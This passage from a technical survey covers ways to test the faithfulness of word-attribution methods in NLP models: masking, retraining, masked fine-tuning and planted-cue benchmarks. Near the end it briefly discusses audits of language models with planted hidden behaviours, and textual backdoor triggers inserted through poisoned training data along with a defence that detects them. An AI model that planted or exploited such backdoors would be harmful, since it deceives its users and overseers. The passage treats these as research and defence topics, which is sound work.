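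They accept masking as a way to compare explanations of one model, and the cross-task experiment is closer to this use. It compares two ways of choosing words on the same receiving model, so that model's general sensitivity to masking affects both. Their warning does apply to comparing the PI gap with the NLI gap.

But the cause they describe can affect any masking test. The task also affects whether masking should change the answer. Two identical questions can stop being paraphrases if masking removes different words from each, but a harmless comment stays harmless however many words are removed.

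### Two oddities in the cross-task tables

Javorský and colleagues published accuracies for every combination of removal rates, and two patterns in them are hard to explain by missing information alone. They do not discuss either one, so the explanations below are inferences from their numbers.

The first concerns the PI model. With 80% of the first question removed, the model's accuracy depends on the second question as follows. The random column again comes from subtracting the published differences.

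| Removed from the second question | NLI scores | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.3 | 55.0 |
| 20% | 62.4 | 54.8 |
| 40% | 63.6 | 54.3 |
| 60% | 64.7 | 53.6 |
| 80% | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| 90% | 59.8 | 51.6 |
| 100% | 49.7 | 50.1 |

Removing most of the second question raises accuracy by almost five points, even though the model then has less text to use. Cutting only the second question by 80% gives 62.6%, so the order of the questions hardly matters. The likely cause is a mismatch between the two texts. The model compares the average token vectors of the two questions, and a two-word fragment will have a different average from a complete question even if they mean the same thing. Cutting both questions equally using the NLI scores often leaves the same words in two paraphrases, so they look alike again. Random removal leaves different words in each, so cutting the second question as well lowers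 accuracy.

Part of the advantage over random removal may therefore come from treating the two questions consistently. A better control would give each word in the vocabulary one random score and use that score in both questions. Identical questions would then lose the same words, but the choice of words would still be arbitrary.

However, consistency can't explain the whole advantage. When only the first question loses half its tokens, there is no second selection to match, but the NLI scores still beat random removal by 11.3 points (77.3% against 66.0%). When only the second question loses half its tokens, the difference is 12.2 points.

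The NLI results are also odd. With the whole premise removed and the hypothesis intact, the NLI model still reaches 42.8% accuracy, against 33.3% for guessing. No model can work out how a hypothesis relates to a premise it does not have, so the extra accuracy must come from clues in the hypotheses. Researchers have found such clues in SNLI before, a side effect of how people wrote the sentences. Accuracy above chance therefore does not prove that the words left in a partly masked premise contributed anything.

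Accuracy then rises to 45.1% as 60% of the hypothesis tokens are removed by PI score. Removing tokens at random gives an accuracy within half a point of this, so the rise has little to do with the scores. It probably reflects how the model handles a full sentence next to an empty one.

In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) trained new models on SNLI with one sentence of each pair, apparently the premise, completely masked. An LSTM reached 67% accuracy and RoBERTa 71%. On intact pairs, the LSTM reached 78%, almost the same as the cross-task NLI model. A model can therefore reach about 67% from the hypothesis alone, but the NLI model, which was not trained on empty premises, got only 42.8% on them.

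Only about 11 of the 35.6 points that the NLI model loses when the premise is removed seem unavoidable. The other 24 or so may come partly from the unfamiliar input and partly from clues in the hypothesis that the model never needed to learn. The comparison is rough because the models and training data differ, and an empty premise is the most extreme case. Even so, it shows that a fall in accuracy can greatly overstate how much useful information was lost.

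### What the random baseline controls for

The natural defence is that random removal also damages the sentences. If both procedures remove five words out of ten, both leave short, broken text, so the difference between their results should reflect which words are missing.

To see how far this works, split the loss of accuracy into two parts. Let $I$ be the loss from missing information and $F$ the loss from the unfamiliar form of the text. If the two simply add up, the advantage of the scores over random removal is

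$$\text{gap} = (I_{\text{random}} - I_{\text{scores}}) + (F_{\text{random}} - F_{\text{scores}})$$

The experiment is meant to measure the first bracket. The second is zero only if both procedures produce equally unfamiliar text.

The baseline removes any effect that depends only on the number of missing tokens. This includes the effect of shortening the sentence and, when tokens are removed from only one sentence, most of the effect of the difference in length between the two. The baseline also removes the contribution of an intact hypothesis, because the hypothesis is the same under both procedures.

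The baseline does not remove effects that depend on the kind of fragment left after masking. Keeping half of the guitar question could leave "I learn play guitar quickly" if the scores choose the words, and "How to play the ?" if words are removed at random. The first looks like something a person might type into a search box, and a model trained on Quora questions may handle it better for that reason alone. The baseline also does not remove the mismatch between two questions that have lost different words. Both effects probably favour the scores, so the published gaps for the PI model may be somewhat too large as measures of information, though the tables do not show by how much.

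It would help to know how often the receiving model predicts each class at each removal rate. A model that labeled every damaged pair a non-paraphrase would score exactly 50%. The PI model scores 51.8% at 90% random removal, which could mean that it almost always predicts the same class or that its predictions are nearly random.

### Retraining on the masked text

One remedy is to train new models on inputs with parts already removed, so the gaps themselves should no longer cause errors. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed this method for image classifiers and called it remove and retrain, or ROAR. The experimenter scores the whole dataset, removes the top-scored 10% of each input, and trains a new model on what is left. The experimenter repeats these steps at 20%, 30% and so on, then runs the same series with random removal. If the new models do worse after removal by score than after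 random removal, the scores identified useful information.

ROAR can give misleading results when a text contains redundant words. Madsen and colleagues, who adapted it to text, use the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." A faithful explanation of a model that relies on "great" gives "liked" a low score. When "great" is removed, the retrained model can learn to use "liked" instead, so its accuracy hardly falls and the faithful explanation looks useless.

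Their version, Recursive ROAR, computes new scores after each round of training. Once the model relies on "liked", a faithful method should give that word a high score, and the next round removes it. They tested this on an artificial task with 16 input features, four of which carry the same information and the rest none. Recursive ROAR removed the four informative features first, as it should, and the original ROAR did not.

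To summarise the results in one number, they divide two areas on a plot of performance against the share of masked tokens:

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\text{area between the random curve and the scored curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and the level at full masking}}$$

Higher values mean more faithful scores, and values at or below zero mean the scores did no better than chance. On SNLI, integrated gradients got 56.7% for RoBERTa and −13.9% for the LSTM, while the LSTM's attention weights got 36.5%. No method was consistently the best across eight datasets. Performance usually dropped most when the first 10% or 20% of tokens were masked, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that the scores become noisy for less important words. They did not test DiffMask, but the finding is a concern for the cross-task experiment because it starts with the least important words.

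Retraining can also leak the correct answer, which makes scores look less faithful than they are. The scores in these tests are computed for the correct label, so they can depend on it. Suppose a method gives "and" a high score in positive reviews but not in negative ones. Masking then removes "and" from the positive reviews only, and the new model can learn that a review containing "and" is negative. In one question-answering task, RoBERTa's performance rose slightly after 60% of the tokens were masked.

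ROAR takes a lot of compute because every removal rate needs its own model and each experiment needs several random seeds. More importantly, retraining replaces the model that the scores were supposed to explain. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their test evaluates an architecture, not a specific trained model. The test is a form of cross-model masking in which the receiving model has the same design and task as the source model. Anyone who rejects cross-model masking because the scores should explain the source model's own reasons should have the same objection to ROAR.

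This objection matters less for measuring the meaning of words, which was the aim of the cross-task experiment. Leakage should also be a smaller problem in that experiment if the NLI interpreter scores each question separately, because its scores then can't depend on whether a pair is a paraphrase. The models are also small, and training them took Javorský and colleagues less than two hours on one graphics processor. Retraining the PI models would show how much useful information the selected words contain, but the models could also learn to use the selection itself as a clue, as other classifiers trained on extracts can.

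### Models trained to accept masks

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) avoid repeated training by preparing the model for masked text in advance. Models such as BERT and RoBERTa are pretrained on text with about 12% to 15% of the tokens masked, while a masking test may hide all of them. Fine-tuning on a specific task, usually with intact text, can also make a model lose its ability to handle the mask token.

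Their procedure, masked fine-tuning, changes this last stage of training. Half of the examples in each batch stay intact. For each of the others, the procedure draws a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of tokens at random. The resulting model can classify both complete texts and texts with any number of masks, so the same model can be used and tested without a substitute.

On 16 datasets, masked fine-tuning did not reduce RoBERTa's performance on intact text. It did take up to about twice as many passes over the data, and the larger RoBERTa model sometimes failed to train properly on two artificial tasks. When every token was masked, models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than always guessing the most common class, which shows that the masks themselves impaired their predictions. Models with masked fine-tuning did about as well as that guess, which is normally the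 best possible result without any words.

Training a model on randomly masked text does not guarantee that text masked by importance will be familiar to it, so Madsen and colleagues tested this separately for each attribution method. They compared the model's internal values on the masked test texts with its values on randomly masked validation texts, then calculated how unlikely the difference would be if both came from the same distribution. Only models trained with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. Passing does not prove that every input was familiar, because such a test can only detect unfamiliar inputs.

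They then masked the top-scored tokens in steps, recomputing the scores after each step. The table shows the area, in per cent, between the curves for random and score-based masking on short film reviews. The signed versions separate words that support the predicted class from words that oppose it.

| Method | Area |
|---|---|
| Search for the most damaging order of masks | 56.4 |
| Single deletion, signed | 51.6 |
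| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 |
| Single deletion, unsigned | 16.6 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 13.7 |
| Gradient | 12.2 |
| Gradient × input, signed | −3.7 |

The methods that themselves use masking perform best. This was expected, partly because these models give sensible answers on masked text and partly because of the circularity that Ju and colleagues found, which remains even when the inputs are familiar. The search in the first row even optimises the test result directly.

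The method's main drawback is that the model needs this training before anyone can test its explanations. An auditor who receives a finished model can't use the method without changing the model. The method also relies on models that learned to fill in masks, so it does not apply directly to models that only predict the next word.

The idea would be easy to try in the cross-task experiment, because Javorský and colleagues trained their models themselves and could train each one again with random words deleted from half of the examples. If the gap over random removal stayed near 12 points when both questions lost 30% of their tokens, unfamiliar text probably wouldn't explain most of the gap. Deleting words independently from the two sentences would also teach the PI model that paraphrases need not contain the same words.

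### Masking part of each word

A gentler approach is to damage words in proportion to their scores. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, point out that the usual tests treat all removed words alike, even if one scored far higher than another. Their soft masking leaves every token in place but sets some of the numbers in its embedding to zero:

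$$x'_i = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and each entry of $e_i$ is 1 with probability $q_i$ and 0 otherwise. For sufficiency, $q_i$ equals the word's attribution score $a_i$, so a word with a score of 0.8 keeps about 614 of the 768 numbers in its BERT embedding. For comprehensiveness, $q_i = 1 - a_i$, so the same word loses about 614 of them.

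They judged each metric by how often it rated real attribution scores as more faithful than random scores for the same text. Across four datasets and five attribution methods, comprehensiveness rated the real scores higher in 39.4% of comparisons, and its soft version did so in 52.9%. For sufficiency, the soft version raised the figure from 34.9% to 46.2%, still less than half. Ties may explain some of the low values, because the formulas count any rise in the predicted class's probability as no change. The comparison also assumes that real scores are more faithful than random ones, which is what such metrics are meant to test.

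Soft masking takes the least work of these remedies because it needs no retraining and no choice of how many words to remove. However, Zhao and Aletras do not show that embeddings full of zeros are any closer to a model's training inputs than text with missing words is. Partly masked tokens can also carry a lot of information, as they did in the DNA classifier of Berman and colleagues.

DiffMask scores would suit this test because they lie between 0 and 1. But the result would depend on the size of the scores as well as their order, so the rescaling within each sentence would affect it.

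### Comparing translations instead of deleting words

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, avoid damaged text by using multilingual natural language inference models. If such a model processes an English sentence and its German translation in the same way, a faithful method should give matching words similar scores.

The test uses only ordinary sentences as inputs. It computes attribution scores for the English and German versions and uses a separate program to match their words. Where one English word corresponds to several German ones, the test adds the German scores, so "8pm" receives the combined score of "20" and "Uhr". It then calculates the rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

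With two multilingual models and translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, average correlations ranged from almost 0 to 0.72. They depended heavily on how the researchers combined the values for a word's embedding into one score. For gradient × input, averaging the values gave a correlation of 0.06, while taking the square root of the summed squares, which discards the sign, gave 0.72.

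One weakness of the test is that second place went to a method whose scores seem not to depend on the model's output at all. The method scores words by the activations in one layer of the network. It reached 0.70, and its result was exactly the same whether the researchers explained the model's top prediction or its error. Scores that don't depend on the output can't show why a model chose "contradiction" over "entailment". A fixed list of function words in each language would probably do well on the test too, since "the" usually corresponds to another article.

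A faithful method could also fail the test. Madsen and colleagues object that a model may use different cues in different languages, in which case faithful scores should differ. Correlations were lower for the languages that the models handled worst, but this could mean either that the explanations were worse or that the models used different cues there.

The remedies also lead to different conclusions about which methods are good. Single deletion was among the best on models trained to accept masks, while occlusion, which also scores a word by removing it, had a correlation of only 0.15 in the translation test. The models and tasks differ, so the two tests may both be valid. But avoiding damaged text is not enough to settle which scores are faithful.

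### Masked text in recent models

The newest approach trains a language model on masked text from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model from Guide Labs with eight billion parameters. It learns by restoring masked words instead of only predicting the next one. During training, each block of text gets its own random masking rate between 0% and 100%, so heavily masked text is normal input for this model.

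Their first condition for faithfulness, which they call validity, is that a test may only change the input in ways that training has prepared the model for. The second, agreement, is that the scores must predict how those changes affect the output. Ordinary next-word models generally fail the first condition because they have no trained way to represent a missing word, so even a zero embedding or a padding token is an unfamiliar input.

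Steerling-8B explains its outputs using integrated gradients with the mask token as the baseline. This avoids the problem with the zero embedding, but integrated gradients also evaluates the model at points between the baseline and the real word. Madsen and colleagues describe these points as states the model was trained on, which seems too generous, because its training inputs contained masks and words but never blends of the two. Even if a model handles masks well enough for its predictions on masked text to be valid evidence, its attribution scores can still mispredict the effect of masking a word.

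This approach requires a new model trained with masking, such as Steerling-8B. The company that built it reports that the model's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling-8B also includes components that link its outputs to human-readable concepts, so the comparison does not show how much masking alone affects performance.

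Most classifiers have had no such training, but researchers still test their explanations by masking. *Behind the [MASK]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, 2026) studies three BERT models that detect dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. Two are ordinary classifiers, one of which also receives a prompt ending with a mask token. The third, DAPF, receives the same prompt and predicts the diagnosis as the word that replaces the mask. DAPF was slightly more accurate, at 82.9% against 80.8% for the other two.

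The words in each of 48 test transcripts were ranked by how strongly integrated gradients linked them to a dementia prediction. A deletion test masked the top words, and an insertion test restored masked words. Positive numbers in the table mean that the predicted probability of dementia fell in the deletion test or rose in the insertion test, as the scores implied.

| Model | Test | 5% of tokens | 20% | 50% |
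|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPF | Deletion | 0.008 | 0.006 | −0.032 |
| DAPF | Insertion | −0.019 | −0.035 | −0.092 |
| Ordinary classifier | Deletion | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Ordinary classifier | Insertion | 0.037 | 0.081 | 0.122 |
| Classifier with prompt | Deletion | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Classifier with prompt | Insertion | 0.028 | 0.079 | 0.123 |

Restoring the words that supposedly pointed to dementia made DAPF less likely to predict it. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde conclude that DAPF's word scores are less faithful than those of the ordinary classifiers. They also warn that the effects at 50% may be partly due to unfamiliar input.

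That warning may also matter for the smaller percentages. DAPF learned to put its diagnosis at a mask token, so extra masks in the transcript could disturb it more than they disturb the other two models. Crothers and colleagues also advise against comparing masking results between models. DAPF's scores may well be unfaithful, and a second attribution method agreed only partly with the first about which words mattered. Training all three models on transcripts with random masks, then repeating the test, would help to separate the effect of bad scores from the effect of masking itself.

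## Testing scores on models whose reasons are known

Masked fine-tuning makes predictions on incomplete text more trustworthy, but the experimenter still doesn't know which words the model used. A third view is that researchers should test attribution methods on models whose reasons they know because they built those reasons in. DiffMask's counting task does this with a very small network.

A model's reasons are most certain when researchers set its weights themselves. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of four LSTMs so that they perfectly solved simple tasks on artificial strings of symbols. All five attribution methods tested gave wrong explanations for these models. *Tracr* (2023) applies a similar approach to transformers, but warns that results for such models may not hold for trained ones. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research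 in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) describes this as a trade-off between realistic data and a known right answer.

Planted cues are a compromise. The model trains as usual on mostly ordinary text, but in some texts the experimenter knows which word decides the answer.

### How a planted-cue test works

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, set out the procedure for text classifiers. In its simplest form, it has five steps:

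1. Invent two tokens that do not occur in the data, one for each class.
2. Copy some of the texts, insert one of the two tokens at a random position in each copy, and label the copy according to the token, whatever the text says.
3. Train one model on the original texts plus the altered copies, and another on the original texts only.
4. Test both models on new texts that all contain a planted token. The first should be right nearly every time and the second half the time.
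5. Compute attribution scores for the first model and check whether the planted token ranks first.

The fourth step confirms that the model relies on the cue. A positive review is as likely to carry the negative token as the positive one, so nothing else in these texts predicts the label. The original texts in the training data stop the model from learning to detect only the positive token and call everything else negative, because that rule would misclassify every ordinary positive review.

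Bastings and colleagues used short film-review sentences, full IMDB reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and made each dataset 20% larger by adding altered copies. They trained BERT and an LSTM with three types of cue: a single token, a class token that counts only if another special token is present, and a pair of tokens whose order determines the label. For the last two types, they also put single tokens from the cue into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone did not indicate the label.

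The models trained with cues reached at least 99.7% accuracy on every test set of altered texts, while those trained without them got 50%. Accuracy on the original texts, averaged over the three types of cue, fell by at most 0.6 points. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this procedure shows what a model relies on, which human annotations of important words cannot do.

### The best method depends on the model

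The table gives precision, in per cent, on the short film reviews. Precision is the share of top-ranked tokens that belong to the cue, counting the top token for a single-token cue and the top two for other cues.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 99 | 99 | 100 | 95 | 50 | 51 |
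| Gradient × input | 29 | 58 | 31 | 100 | 76 | 92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 29 | 58 | 31 | 100 | 72 | 83 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 71 | 58 | 71 | 100 | 87 | 71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 98 | 88 | 77 | 100 | 84 | 85 |

The length of the gradient ranks words exactly as sensitivity analysis does. Sensitivity analysis did worse than LRP in the early deletion experiments, but here it is the best method for BERT. On the LSTM, it finds only about half of the tokens in two-token cues. Gradient × input shows nearly the opposite pattern. This contrast supports Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task.

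Small choices within a method also affect the results. Integrated gradients finds BERT's single-token cue 29% of the time with the zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for text, and 71% of the time with the mask token as baseline. Averaging a gradient's values instead of taking its length lowers precision for BERT from 99% to about 41%. These differences are large, but each result comes from a single training run, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

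### Making the model rely on the cue

A model need not use a cue that matches the label if the rest of the input also predicts the label. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found this problem in an earlier image test that paired dogs and birds with particular backgrounds. A classifier could do well using either the animal or the background alone, so there was no single correct explanation.

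Their remedy is to weaken the original evidence. They keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add a cue that matches the new label. In a task with two classes, a model that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

With $r = 0.5$ the limit is 50%, so a model that reaches 97% must be using the cue.

In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave random labels to 12,000 beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. An LSTM with attention reached over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles, since the labels were otherwise random. Faithful scores would therefore give the articles nearly all the weight. Instead, the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words. Their average share of attention over eleven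 training runs was 10.3%.

They then made the articles informative in only one half of each review. When the informative articles were in the first half, they received 15.9% of the attention and the uninformative ones 5.9%, with large differences between runs. When they were in the second half, they received 12.0% and the uninformative ones about 12.6%.

One likely reason is that attention in this model applies to the LSTM's internal states, and the state at "beer" may already encode that "the" came before it. The model can therefore use an article while attending to a different word. Attention still fails as an attribution method here, because a reader would conclude that "beer" mattered.

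Models that first select words and then classify only those words did much better. They selected the articles almost perfectly in the first experiment, although one type also selected uninformative articles in the second. For images, SHAP was the best of five methods, but only 69% of its scores fell within the altered areas, which covered 40% of the image on average.

### Rarer cues and language models

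In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) consider the earlier planted cues extreme cases and use a more natural kind, actors' names in film reviews. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on 24,862 reviews and put a name that always matched the label into about 0.3% of them. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when they replaced the original actor with the one linked to negative reviews. A name that appeared in only 0.1% of the reviews and matched the label 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by 4 points.

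Eshuijs and colleagues compared integrated gradients, LIME and their own method, which traces scores back from the attention heads that push the output towards one label. They measured how well each method's scores separated the planted name from a random name in the same reviews. Their own method gave the widest separation, followed by LIME and then integrated gradients. However, they had designed it after studying how these same models process names, so the test probably favours it. Switching off the heads it identified cut the average harm done by misleading names from 30 points to 6, which is good evidence that those heads matter.

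For larger models, researchers often plant whole statements instead of label cues. *TracLLM* (2025) tests whether a method can find invented statements in a long context after a model has used them to answer a question. With one planted statement, the method's recall was 0.96 and its precision was 0.63. Removing the passages it found lowered the model's accuracy from 76% to zero. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) scores single tokens on a curated dataset with distracting text. Gradient and attention methods failed to find the tokens that caused the answer in this dataset.

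### Would a method that finds a planted cue find natural evidence?

A planted token is rare, conspicuous and decisive. Natural evidence often consists of many words that each shift the prediction slightly, and a method could find the token every time but still rank these words badly. In their 2021 paper on retraining, Madsen and colleagues call tests with planted cues the most valid of those they review, but warn that a model may behave very differently on texts with and without the cue. In later work on masked fine-tuning, they add that the results depend on the model and task, so they see no basis for generalising them to the models people want to explain.

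The experimenter also knows what to look for, unlike most users. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found that several kinds of explanation were ineffective at detecting a spurious cue when the user did not know the cue in advance (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). Attribution methods could also indicate a cue that the model did not use. To deal with such false alarms, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanations of models that learned a cue with those of models that did not.

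Recent work on large language models strengthens the objection, although it tests tools that read a model's internal activations, not word scores. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted habits such as a preference for Italian food in small language models. They used several training methods and matched how often the resulting models showed each habit. One tool identified the habit in 41.1% of attempts on average when the researchers had trained the habit in directly, but in only 16.3% when the model had learned it from another model's answers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) also found that success depends on the planting method. Tools that use a model's internals raised an auditing agent's success from 40.2% to 46.9% when the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but made almost no difference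 when the models had learned it from example conversations.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three such tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the error to one answer in 30. An AI agent had to predict whether edits like this would change the behaviour, and none of the tools improved its predictions. All three had been useful in earlier tests with planted behaviour.

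Zhou and colleagues suggest that planted cues work like unit tests in software. A method that passes may still do badly elsewhere, but one that misses the only informative word in a text has a serious fault. A failure is therefore stronger evidence than a pass. Researchers can also make the cues weaker, spread them over several words and plant them in different ways.

In some applications, finding planted cues is itself the goal. An attacker can poison training data so that a trigger word changes a model's predictions. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) uses a version of LRP to find such triggers, which score higher than ordinary words in poisoned models.

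Researchers can also look for natural cues and confirm them separately. *UNMASK* (2026) checks texts that contain a suspected cue but whose correct label contradicts it. If the model chooses the cue's label more often for these texts than for texts without the cue, the model probably relies on the cue. Karvonen and colleagues' edits provide more direct evidence and leave the text intact.

### A proposed experiment with two cues

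Planted cues could show what cross-model masking measures. The experiment below is a proposal, not a published study. Its closest precedent, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), compares attribution scores between pairs of image models for which the relative importance of features is known.

The proposed experiment trains models A and B on the same film reviews, but with different labels:

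1. Choose four names that do not occur in the reviews. For model A, "Anna" means positive and "Bella" negative. For model B, "Carl" means positive and "David" negative.
2. Put one of A's names into a random half of the reviews, and one of B's names into another random half, chosen independently. Choose each name by a coin flip.
3. Label each review separately for each model. If it contains one of the model's names, the name determines the label. If not, the label is the review's real sentiment.
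4. Check that swapping "Anna" for "Bella" changes model A's prediction but not model B's, and make the corresponding check for "Carl" and "David".
5. Take new reviews with one name from each pair, compute attribution scores from both models, and mask both models' inputs with both sets of scores.

Zhou and colleagues pointed out that a model can base a decision on the absence of a cue. If every review contained "Anna" or "Bella", model A could base its predictions only on whether "Anna" appears, and a faithful explanation of a negative prediction would not give "Bella" a high score. Using real sentiment in the third step prevents this problem.

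Suppose each model is always right when its name remains. When the name is gone, nothing left in the review predicts the label, so accuracy is 50%. If the name survives masking in a share $q$ of the reviews, expected accuracy is

$$q \cdot 1 + (1-q)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{1+q}{2}$$

Take reviews of 20 tokens, made up of two names, nine other content words and nine function words or punctuation marks. Ideal faithful scores give the source model's name 1 and everything else 0. Scores that track only content words give the names and the other nine content words 1 and the rest 0. Ties are broken at random. The expected accuracies, in per cent, are:

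| Scores | Lowest 50% removed: A | B | Lowest 90% removed: A | B | Top word removed: A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to A | 100 | 73.7 | 100 | 52.6 | 50 | 100 |
| Faithful to B | 73.7 | 100 | 52.6 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Content words only | 95.5 | 95.5 | 59.1 | 59.1 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Random removal | 75 | 75 | 55 | 55 | 97.5 | 97.5 |

When half the tokens are removed, scores faithful to model A always keep A's name. That leaves nine places for the other 19 tokens, so B's name is kept in 9/19 of the reviews and model B reaches 73.7%, slightly below the random baseline. Content-word scores beat the baseline by 20.5 points on both models, though they explain neither. An experimenter who looked only at transfer would prefer them to the faithful scores, as in the four cases with "dull" and "boring".

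Comparing the two models corrects this. If a set of scores keeps the source model's name in a share $q_{\text{own}}$ of the reviews and the other model's name in a share $q_{\text{other}}$, the difference in accuracy is

$$\frac{q_{\text{own}} - q_{\text{other}}}{2}$$

A real method might keep the source model's name 90% of the time and the other name 70% of the time. The accuracies would then be 95% and 85%, compared with 75% for random removal. The 10-point difference between the models would show that the scores contain some information specific to the source model. The second model's 10-point gain over random removal would come from a general preference for names or content words.

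Removing only the top word also avoids most of the out-of-distribution objection. Half of the training reviews lack the model's name, so a review without it is familiar input. When most of the text is removed, the remaining fragments could confuse a model even if its name is still there. The experimenter can measure this effect by keeping both names, removing other words at random, and recording how far accuracy falls below 100%.

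A single decisive name is easy to find, and a test that uses one cannot detect hindsight bias, because keeping only the name is the correct explanation. A harder test could insert several names and base the label on which of a model's two names occurs more often. Another could make each name match the label only 80% of the time. With half the tokens removed, scores faithful to model A would then give about 80% accuracy on model A and 64% on model B, compared with 65% for random removal.

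Researchers could also add the same names to the training data for NLI and PI. The experiment would then be a cross-task evaluation with DiffMask and the architecture Javorský and colleagues used, except that the reason for some of each model's answers would be known.
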